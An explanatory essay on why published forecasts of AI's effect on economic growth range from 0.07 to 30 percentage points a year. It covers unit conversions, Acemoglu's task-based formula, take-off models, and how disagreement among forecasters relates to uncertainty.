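# What disagreement among forecasts of AI's economic effects reveals about uncertainty

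## What is being forecast, and what do disagreement and uncertainty mean?

Since 2023, economists at banks, universities and research institutes have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. A table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen of them, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. If growth goes from 2% to 3% a year, it has risen by one percentage point. An effect at the low end of the range would be too small to detect in national statistics, while one at the high end would double the economy in under three years.

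Economists who study forecasting distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. *Disagreement* is how far apart the central forecasts of different people or models are. *Uncertainty* is how widely the outcome could vary around a forecast. Either can be large while the other is small, so the width of the range of AI forecasts is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the future is. Some of that width reflects neither disagreement nor uncertainty, because it comes from comparing forecasts of different quantities.

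### Growth, productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Growth" nearly always means the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation. GDP grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so if hours grow by 0.5% and labour productivity by 1.5%, GDP grows by about 2%.

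Labour productivity can rise because workers have more machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, compares three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so both firms use the same total inputs to dig the same length of trench. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day. He gets more from the same inputs, perhaps through better scheduling or more skilful driving, so his firm has higher total factor productivity (TFP). For a whole economy, TFP growth is the output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

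TFP is thus a remainder, which economists use as their best stand-in for technological progress. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, splits labour productivity growth into three parts: better-skilled workers, more capital for each hour of work (capital deepening), and TFP. In the United States, capital deepening contributed about 0.3 points a year in the 2010s and about 0.9 points from 2023 on, while TFP improved only modestly. Sytsma does not attribute the change to AI, but the figures show that labour productivity growth can speed up mostly because firms are buying equipment.

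Many of the AI estimates start out as TFP estimates, and a TFP gain turns into a larger gain in labour productivity. Suppose AI lets firms get 1% more output from the same workers and machines. Each machine now earns more, so some machines that were not worth buying last year are worth buying now. Firms invest until the return on capital falls back to its old level, by which time capital has grown in step with output. In the textbook model

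$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ hours worked and $A$ TFP, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly one third. If hours stay fixed and capital grows as fast as output, then output growth $g_Y$ equals $g_A + \alpha g_Y$, which gives

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at one third, a 1% gain in TFP ends up as a 1.5% gain in output per hour.

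Two economists can therefore hold the same view and publish different numbers. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The lowest figure in Cunningham's table, 0.07, is a TFP estimate from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. A later OECD-based brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), converts this to 0.1 because it reports labour productivity. The conversion assumes that investment catches up within the decade, but Sytsma notes that slow expansion of the electricity supply could hold that investment back. GDP also depends on how many hours people work, which AI could change. If AI pushed people out of jobs, GDP would gain less than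 labour productivity.

### Ten-year totals and yearly additions

A yearly addition of $g$ compounds over ten years to a total of

$$(1+g)^{10}-1$$

For 0.07 points a year, the formula gives a ten-year gain of 0.7%. Acemoglu's headline figure is the ten-year total, a ceiling of 0.71%, and the yearly figure comes from dividing it by ten. For 1.5 points a year, the formula gives 16%, slightly more than ten times 1.5, because each year's gain builds on the years before. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the extra 1.5 points leave GDP 15.7% higher after ten years, a difference too small to matter here. Compounding matters much more at the top of the range, where ten years of 30% growth multiply an economy almost fourteenfold, while adding up ten lots of 30% would suggest a fourfold rise.

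A total gain over ten years is easy to confuse with a yearly gain, and the error is about tenfold. Cunningham lists two forecasts that feature the figure 1.5. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to leave GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points *a year* to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Goldman's ten years also start only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so the two forecasts do not cover the same decade.

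Two forecasters can give the same number for 2035 and be very far apart about 2060, because they can disagree about what happens after the ten years. If AI gives a one-off boost, growth drops back to its old rate and GDP stays on a higher path. If AI speeds up research and so raises the growth rate permanently, the gap between GDP with and without AI keeps widening.

### Three kinds of number on one chart

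A modeller who estimates AI's *contribution* to growth compares two imagined economies, one with AI and one without. Filippucci and colleagues, for instance, combine estimates of how much faster AI makes a task, what share of each industry's tasks it can help with, and how many firms will adopt it. A result of 0.4 points means growth will be 0.4 points higher than it would have been without AI. Growth could still fall, because a recession or a shrinking workforce could outweigh AI's contribution. The estimate is also hard to check afterwards, because nobody observes the economy without AI.

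A survey forecast of *total growth* reflects all influences on the economy together, including AI, demography, wars and interest rates. The best-known source in the United States is the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF), the country's oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional branch of the US central bank, took it over in 1990. The panelists are professional forecasters at banks, consultancies and universities, and there have been about 40 of them on average since 1990 (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). They answer anonymously, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow individuals from survey to survey. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey for the euro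 area since 1999, with a little under 60 respondents on average.

In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast was for GDP to grow by 2.1% a year over the next ten years and productivity by 1.8%. The median is the middle value when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme answers barely move it. The 2.1% includes whatever growth the panelists expect from AI, but that part can't be separated from the rest. A chart that puts 2.1 next to Acemoglu's 0.07 therefore compares total growth with a small part of it.

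The last kind of forecast is a *conditional forecast*, which predicts what would happen if a given condition held. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast growth overall, and then in a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. On average they gave that scenario a 14% chance, so an extra percentage point of growth in it would raise an overall average by only 0.14 points.

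The people Karger and colleagues surveyed included 38 *superforecasters*. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Later research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. Their record is mainly on geopolitical questions, so it is good evidence that they handle probabilities well but weaker evidence that they can forecast economic growth in 2050.

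Cunningham's table has all of these pitfalls in a single column, headed "Annual Excess Growth". The 30 at the top comes from a model by the research institute Epoch AI, which yields total world growth of 30% a year. Recent growth has averaged about 3%, so the excess is nearer 27 points. A more serious problem is that the 0.07 at the other end is the most Acemoglu actually expects from AI, while Ege Erdil, the Epoch work's lead author, has said he does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. Part of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from comparing a belief with a model's output.

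The economists' 2.5% forecast in the Karger survey is about half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts from governments and private forecasters. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the economists' estimate of AI's contribution, because the other forecasts may already include some effect from AI, and the economists may be more optimistic about other things.

### Point forecasts and density forecasts

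A *point forecast* is a single number, such as "2% growth next year". Clements and colleagues note that the surveys don't specify whether forecasters should give the mean (the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), the median, or the mode (the most likely outcome). The choice matters little for ordinary growth forecasts but can matter a lot for AI. If a forecaster sees a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of a take-off to 12%, the median and the mode are both 2%, but the mean is 3%. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore report 2% and 3% and appear to disagree.

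A *density forecast* is a set of probabilities spread over the possible outcomes. The Philadelphia Fed gives its panelists 11 ranges for annual GDP growth, and each panelist divides 100% among them. Karger and colleagues asked for percentiles. A forecaster's 10th percentile is the rate she thinks growth has a 10% chance of falling below, and her 90th percentile is the rate she thinks it has a 10% chance of exceeding. These probabilities show uncertainty that a point forecast leaves out. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reported a median forecast of 2.5% annualized growth for that quarter, but the panelists on average saw a 13.3% chance that GDP would shrink.

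When surveys ask forecasters to assign probabilities to fixed ranges, the lowest and highest ranges are usually open-ended. Clements and colleagues report that in early 2009, so many respondents to the European Central Bank's survey had become pessimistic about growth that their probabilities piled up in the bottom range. This made it impossible to calculate their uncertainty properly, because that range had no lower limit. The same problem could occur in the top range if forecasters came to expect an AI boom.

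Modellers often publish a range without assigning probabilities to it, so it is not a density forecast. Filippucci and colleagues, for example, give a range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for the United States and the United Kingdom, where the low end assumes slow adoption and the high end assumes fast adoption. They don't say how likely either case is, or how likely the true figure is to fall outside the range.

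### Five forecasters who all say 2%

Two statistics describe how spread out a set of numbers is. The *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance from the average, calculated as the square root of the mean squared distance. The *interquartile range* is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or the width of the middle half of the numbers, and a single extreme answer hardly affects it. The Philadelphia Fed uses the interquartile range to measure disagreement, according to its *Cross-Sectional Forecast Dispersion* page.

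Either statistic measures disagreement when calculated from many people's point forecasts, and one person's uncertainty when calculated from that person's probabilities.

Suppose five forecasters all predict 2% growth, but each considers anything from 0% to 4% equally likely. They don't disagree, but each is very uncertain, thinking the economy could well stagnate or boom. Someone who saw only the five point forecasts would not see this uncertainty.

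Now suppose five other forecasters predict 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and each is sure their forecast is within a quarter of a percentage point of the true value. Disagreement is large, but each forecaster's own uncertainty is very small.

| | Point forecasts | Each forecaster's range | Disagreement: standard deviation | Disagreement: interquartile range | Uncertainty: standard deviation | Uncertainty: interquartile range |
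|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five who agree | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Five who differ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 either side | 1.41 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

*All figures are in percent or percentage points. Each forecaster treats every outcome in the range as equally likely.*

The five forecasters who differ are each confident, but their ranges do not overlap, so at most one range can contain the outcome and at least four of the five will turn out to have been overconfident. A reader who cannot tell which one to trust should be much less certain than any of them. For this reason, uncertainty is also measured by the size of forecasters' eventual errors, not only by the uncertainty they state. If the five who agree kept forecasting 2% while growth came in at 0% one year and 4% another, their wide ranges would have been right, but their agreement would not have helped predict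 growth.

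## Why do published estimates of AI's effect on growth lie so far apart?

Most published estimates below two percentage points a year come from the same short multiplication or an elaboration of it, and they differ because economists use different inputs. The estimates of 18% and 30% come from models in which machines can eventually do every kind of work.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu circulated the multiplication in April 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* later published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. When a task becomes cheaper, a country's TFP rises by the percentage saved on the task times the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. Acemoglu applied it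 to everything AI might affect within ten years:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{labour saving} \times \text{labour's share of cost}$$

The exposed share, 19.9% of GDP, comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. The profitable share comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that at the prices of the time, US firms would save money by automating only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

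On those tasks Acemoglu assumed that AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average of two experimental results: a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15%. Then

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's published 0.71% differs only by rounding.

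Several headline figures that could be mistaken for different economists' forecasts come from this one calculation. Acemoglu lowered his estimate from 0.71% to 0.53% because the experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where a worker can see at once whether the job went well. AI should help less with hard tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* puts the GDP gain at about 1.1%, with a maximum of 1.8%, once firms have bought the extra equipment that higher TFP makes worthwhile. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* gives 1.1% to 1.6% for GDP and roughly 0.05% a year for productivity, which is the 0.53% spread over a decade.

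Walsh reports that Acemoglu has said he would substantially change his estimate only if AI affected a larger share of tasks within the decade or became better at making discoveries, such as new drugs and materials.

### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, published two months after Acemoglu's estimate, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used his formula but changed three of its four inputs. They got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his result.

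| Inputs | Ten-year TFP gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed share raised from 19.9% to 60% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Profitable share raised from 23% to 50% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Labour saving raised from 27% to 40% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| All three changes | 6.8% | 0.68 |

*Each of the middle rows changes one input and keeps Acemoglu's values for the rest.*

The changes multiply the result by about 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5, for a combined factor of 9.7. None of these differences is outlandish, but moderate disagreements about several uncertain numbers grow into a large disagreement about their product.

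The share of work exposed to AI matters most, and it depends on what researchers measure. Studies that assess occupations task by task find that AI could affect 18.5% to 20% of the work. Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) looked instead at the abilities each job requires and got about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel used the 60% figure, noting that it is a share of tasks and that they assumed the share of GDP would be similar.

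Aghion and Bunel have the stronger case on the profitable share. Svanberg's 23% is for computer vision at the prices of the day, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. If that continues, the share of vision tasks worth automating will reach about 50% in a decade, or about 80% if costs halve every year. Neither side could determine from the data available in 2024 whether language models will follow the same pattern.

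Acemoglu puts labour savings at 27% and Aghion and Bunel put them at 40% because they count different experimental results. Acemoglu left out a study in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, because the task was so narrow. For customer service staff, he used the first month's gain of 14%, though the gain settled at about 25% after three months. With the later figure, his two studies would average 32.5%, and the ten-year TFP gain would be 0.85%. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% figure and included the programming study.

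Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by setting every input to its lowest published value and then to its highest. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. The top end requires every input to be at its highest at once, so the range probably overstates the uncertainty about the inputs. It also leaves out uncertainty about the formula itself, which doesn't account for AI speeding up research or creating new products.

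*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The two use nearly identical figures for exposed tasks and labour's share, so the gap between their estimates comes from the productivity gain per task. Others who reject Acemoglu's estimate may disagree with a different input.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were reorganising around electric motors. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as businesses took up computers and the internet. If AI resembles electricity, it adds 1.3 points a year, and if it resembles computers, it adds 0.8. Their formula-based estimate of 0.68 points, converted to labour productivity,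 is about 1.0, which falls between the two. The match is mildly reassuring, but the historical method assumes that AI is about as important as electricity or computers, which is the point most in dispute.

### Jobs, adoption and industries

Briggs and Kodnani at Goldman Sachs published the best-known of the higher estimates in March 2023, a year before Acemoglu's. They started from a US government database of more than 900 occupations. According to Cunningham's summary, they picked 13 of 39 types of work activity as open to AI and assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They assumed AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks (7% of US employment), help workers in jobs where it could do between a tenth and a half (63%), and have no effect on the remaining 30%. They estimated that AI would raise labour productivity growth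 by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

Goldman's ten-year period begins only after widespread adoption. In earlier productivity booms, that point came about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses were using the technology. The forecast therefore leaves out how much of the exposed work firms will find it worthwhile to automate, which is the factor that lowers Acemoglu's estimate most. He puts that share at 23%. Without this limit, his formula gives a TFP gain of 3.1% over ten years, or about 0.5 points a year of labour productivity, so the omission explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest of Goldman's figure has to come from AI affecting more work or saving more time on it.

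The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate (Arnon, 2025) uses a method close to Acemoglu's. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its tasks, which is true of 42% of jobs, and then applies the same 23% as Acemoglu. This leaves about 10% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share. The estimate assumes that labour savings start at 25% and rise to 40% over some decades, and that adoption follows the path of earlier technologies, with 40% to 50% of workers using AI by the end of the first decade. GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075, a one-off boost that arrives slowly. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032. That is well above Acemoglu's 0.07, but the two estimates of the GDP gain, 1.5% and 1.1%, are close for forecasts of this kind.

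In their 2024 paper, Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD replaced the single multiplication with a model of many industries. They assumed a 30% cost saving per task, barely above Acemoglu's 27%, so the difference in results must come from elsewhere. They estimated AI's effect on each industry and then let the industries trade with one another. Cheaper legal or software services lower the costs of the firms that buy them, which raises the total gain. Baumol's cost disease reduces it. If AI makes accounting much cheaper, people don't buy proportionally more accounting. They spend the savings on restaurant meals, nursing care and other services where AI helps less, so industries with slow productivity growth become a bigger part of the economy. The model produced the estimate given earlier of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth.

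Their 2025 brief extended the method to the whole G7. The gain in some of the other countries was as little as half that in the United States and the United Kingdom, which have more finance and information technology. They have since raised their TFP estimate to between 0.3 and 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract that himaginary (2025) reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か*. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026*, as quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, draws on the G7 study and gives labour productivity gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points if adoption is slow, and 1.3 points if firms take up AI as fast as people took up mobile phones and AI's abilities also expand. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would be a noticeable improvement.

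### Where 18% comes from

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) asked what happens to output and wages if AI eventually does everything people can do. They call AI with that ability artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, work consists of many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Capital can do any task below a computation threshold that rises every year. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks only people can still do limit total output.

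In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so automation is never complete. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5. Growth is therefore 1% divided by (1 − 0.5), or 2% a year, which is roughly the long-run rate in rich countries.

In two other scenarios machines can do everything after 20 years or after five, a span Korinek and Suh took from a May 2023 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Output then depends on the sum of machines and workers, and machines can multiply without limit. Growth settles at

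$$g = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 0.18$$

$A$ is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, $\delta$ is the share of capital lost to depreciation, $\rho$ is the rate at which households discount the future, and $\eta$ is their reluctance to put off consumption. With these values, each unit of capital earns 50% a year before depreciation, and households reinvest heavily to get that return. The paper's formula gives a savings rate of 56% of output, more than double what Americans save.

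The 18% therefore follows from the chosen parameters once full automation has happened. If $A$ were 0.3 and the other values stayed the same, growth would be 8%. The formula also does not specify when full automation happens. In the baseline scenario, it comes 20 years after the start, beyond the ten-year horizon of the other estimates.

Two extensions show how much the results depend on the model's other assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops and wages collapse. If AI also automates research, output approaches infinity in finite time. In a fourth scenario, a burst of rapid automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, and wages crash and then recover. Korinek and Suh assign no probabilities to any of these outcomes. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek sensibly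 treated the differences between the scenarios as a reason for governments to keep their policies adaptable. A chart of forecasts that includes Korinek and Suh's 18% but omits their 2% misrepresents their paper.

### Where 30% comes from

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also has machines taking over tasks as computing power grows, but the amount of computing power depends on investment decisions inside the model. Investment goes into chips and into research on better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing power goes to training, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Output rises, and some of it goes back into chips. An imaginary planner who sees the whole economy chooses the investments that give households the most consumption over time.

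In the default run of Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth accelerates because the economy can build more digital workers much faster than it can raise more people.

In the same run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, although they helped build the model. The world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, that developers can capture only part of the benefits of their research, and that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. First-year investment fell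 from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above anything observed, and growth was 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. They could not say for certain why investment in the model is so much higher than actual investment.

They nevertheless concluded that it is a mistake to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it never will. That seems fair as far as it goes. They also warned that adding obstacles until a model gives a believable answer amounts to deciding the answer in advance. But the investment figure is the one output that anyone could check immediately, and it was off by a factor of about fifty, so the model's growth rates deserve little weight as forecasts. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists omissions including technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster, and shortages of training data, which would make it slower.

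Epoch AI's documentation says the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not the institute's own forecasts. Ege Erdil, who started the project, does not expect 30% growth in the United States within ten years and has said that his "timelines for that kind of growth are longer". In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he gave a median estimate of roughly 30 years before even a couple of years of growth above 5%.

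What separates these two models from the low estimates is mostly whether some work stays out of AI's reach. Epoch AI assumed that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and research. Verschuere and Cameron, whose own estimate is $1.5 trillion of extra US output within five years, assumed the opposite. They put the share of work that AI can ever automate at about 12% in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service, and they hold that better models won't raise these ceilings. If a fifth of a job must remain human, then however fast the machine does the rest, the job can go at most five times faster. Their $1.5 trillion is a little under 5% of US GDP, or about 0.9 points a year, so a ceiling on automation is compatible with a gain much larger than Acemoglu's. (Both work for a trading firm that may profit if AI-related assets rise.)

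### Assumptions that AI progress has overtaken

The estimates from 2023 and 2024 describe the AI of those years. Acemoglu's 27% and Aghion and Bunel's 40% both come from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and models have become much better since. Goldman's limit of level 4 out of 7 is well below the difficulty of the intellectual work AI does in late 2026. The 23% figure for profitable tasks was already doubtful for a ten-year forecast when Acemoglu used it, and Penn Wharton was still using it in 2025. Correcting any of these would raise the estimates.

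The line between easy and hard tasks has also moved. AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). These results weaken Acemoglu's argument but don't refute it, because an exam has a marking scheme, unlike the task of diagnosing a patient with a persistent cough.

Adoption has changed less. Under 5% of US firms used AI in early 2024, when the OECD economists were writing, and in May 2026 AI Frontiers cited Census Bureau data showing use below 10% in most sectors. GATE's figure of $25 trillion for 2025 has proved the least accurate, and it erred in the opposite direction.

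### The estimates in common units

The table shows each estimate as extra growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year. For the TFP estimates, this means multiplying by 1.5, the convention in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column about the OECD work. For the two take-off models, it means subtracting the growth that would have happened anyway, which is 2% for Korinek and Suh, from their business-as-usual scenario, and about 3% for GATE, from recent world growth.

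| Estimate | Quantity published | Country | Horizon | Kind of number | Published figure | Extra points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Labour productivity | United States | Ten years after widespread adoption | Conditional on adoption | Just under 1.5 a year | 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | Total output | Stylised rich economy | After full automation | Scenario, no probability | 18% a year | 16 |
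| Acemoglu, April 2024 | TFP | United States | Ten years | Upper estimate of AI's contribution | 0.71% in total | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024, formula | TFP | Rich countries, mostly US data | Ten years | Baseline and range of inputs | 0.68 a year (0.07 to 1.24) | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024, history | Labour productivity | Europe and United States | Ten years | Historical analogy | 0.8 to 1.3 a year | 0.8 to 1.3 |
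| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | TFP | United States | Ten years | Range of scenarios | 0.25 to 0.6 a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| *GATE*, March 2025 | Total output | World | By 2035 | Default run of a model | 30% a year | 27 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, June 2025 | Labour productivity | United States and United Kingdom | Ten years | Range of scenarios | 0.4 to 1.3 a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | Productivity and GDP | United States | To 2035 | Central projection | 1.5% in total | 0.15 |

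The main US estimates of AI's effect on growth over ten years run from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The highest is Goldman's, whose decade has no fixed starting date, and without it the top is 1.3. Including an illustration that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published in May 2023 would raise the top to 2.8. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives 18% over ten years. They then added another point a year for faster innovation. They made no deduction for work where AI isn't worth its cost.

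A gap between 0.1 and 1.5 is still a serious disagreement. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger in one case and 16% larger in the other. But that gap is fifteenfold, while the headline range of 0.1 to 30 is three-hundredfold. Nearly all of the extra width comes from the two take-off models, Korinek and Suh's and GATE.

AI Frontiers converted the headline range into dollars and found a gap that "nears a quadrillion dollars" by 2035. Its chart applies growth rates for the world, rich countries and the United States to US GDP alone. US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026. By 2035 it would be about $340 trillion at 30% annual growth and $39 trillion at 2.1%, a gap of $300 trillion. The gap reaches a quadrillion only if one adds up the output of all ten years from 2026 to 2035. Over the same ten years, the gap in total output is about $23 trillion if growth is 2.1% in one case and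 3.5% in the other, the two ends of the US range when added to a 2% baseline.

Two other comparisons in the article have the unit problem described in the previous section. The article puts Korinek's projection at 25 times Acemoglu's, but it gets that ratio by dividing a yearly rate of 18 by a ten-year total of 0.71. With both as yearly rates, the ratio is about 250. The article also contrasts Goldman's 1.5 with OECD models that "barely break 0.5", and attributes the gap to different views of how much regulation and inertia will slow adoption. But the OECD's 2024 figures of 0.25 to 0.6 are for TFP. In Goldman's units they reach 0.9, or 1.3 in the 2025 version. The two institutions do disagree about adoption, but much less than the article suggests.

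## When does disagreement among forecasters measure uncertainty?

Most surveys of economic forecasters collect only point forecasts, so economists have often used disagreement among forecasters to measure their uncertainty. But forecasters can agree on a number even when none of them is confident in it. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Predictions* (1987), Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros tested whether disagreement and uncertainty move together, using the SPF, whose panelists give both a point forecast and a set of probabilities. They compared the standard deviation of the point forecasts with the average standard deviation of the panelists' probability distributions, and found a positive link that Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, call modest.

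Later findings range from a useful link between disagreement and uncertainty to no link. A formula that Lahiri and Sheng (2010) derived in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* explains much of this variation and offers a way to think about forecasts that nobody can check yet.

### The two parts of a forecast error

Suppose Anna forecasts 2.5% growth and Ben forecasts 1.5%. A banking crisis that neither foresaw then cuts growth to −1%, so Anna's error is −3.5 points and Ben's is −2.5. The crisis accounts for −3 points of each error, and the remaining −0.5 and +0.5 are specific to Anna and Ben. Their forecasts would be one point apart whatever growth turned out to be.

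In general, if $A$ is the outcome and $F_i$ is forecaster $i$'s point forecast, the error is

$$A - F_i = \lambda + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the common shock, which moves the outcome away from every forecast at once, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the individual part, which comes from that forecaster's own data, model or judgement. The derivation assumes that the individual parts average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the common shock.

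The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of unrelated things is the sum of their variances. Forecaster $i$'s error therefore has variance $\sigma_\lambda^2 + \sigma_i^2$, and averaging over all $N$ forecasters gives their typical uncertainty:

$$U = \sigma_\lambda^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

Disagreement is the variance of the forecasts around their average, $\bar F$. Each forecast equals $A - \lambda - \varepsilon_i$, and the average forecast equals $A - \lambda - \bar\varepsilon$. When one is subtracted from the other, the outcome and the common shock both cancel:

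$$F_i - \bar F = -(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)$$

Disagreement therefore depends only on the individual parts. With the usual divisor of $N-1$, its expected value is

$$D = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

This is the second term in the formula for $U$, so

$$U = D + \sigma_\lambda^2$$

Uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance that forecasters expect in common shocks. Nobody can calculate that variance from point forecasts alone, because those forecasts don't include the shocks.

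Under these assumptions, disagreement is always smaller than uncertainty, but it can still be a good guide to *changes* in uncertainty. If the likely size of common shocks is the same every year, $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is constant, and uncertainty rises and falls by the same amount as disagreement. If the likely size varies, uncertainty can jump while disagreement stays the same. Lahiri and Sheng concluded that the reliability of disagreement depends on the stability of the forecasting environment and how far ahead people forecast.

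### A calm year, a volatile year and ten years

The figures below are invented but plausible for GDP growth. In a calm year, forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and common shocks have one of 0.3. The variances, 0.25 and 0.09, add up to 0.34, which gives a total standard deviation of 0.58. Using disagreement to measure uncertainty would therefore understate it by less than a tenth of a point.

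Forecasters may disagree only slightly more in a volatile year, when a financial crisis or a war might break out, because none of them knows whether one will. If common shocks have a standard deviation of 2 in such a year, total uncertainty is 2.09, about three and a half times the disagreement.

| | Disagreement | Common shocks | Total uncertainty | Disagreement's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
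| Calm year | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 74% |
| Volatile year | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.09 | 8% |
| Growth rate ten calm years ahead | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 29% |

*The first three columns are standard deviations in percentage points.*

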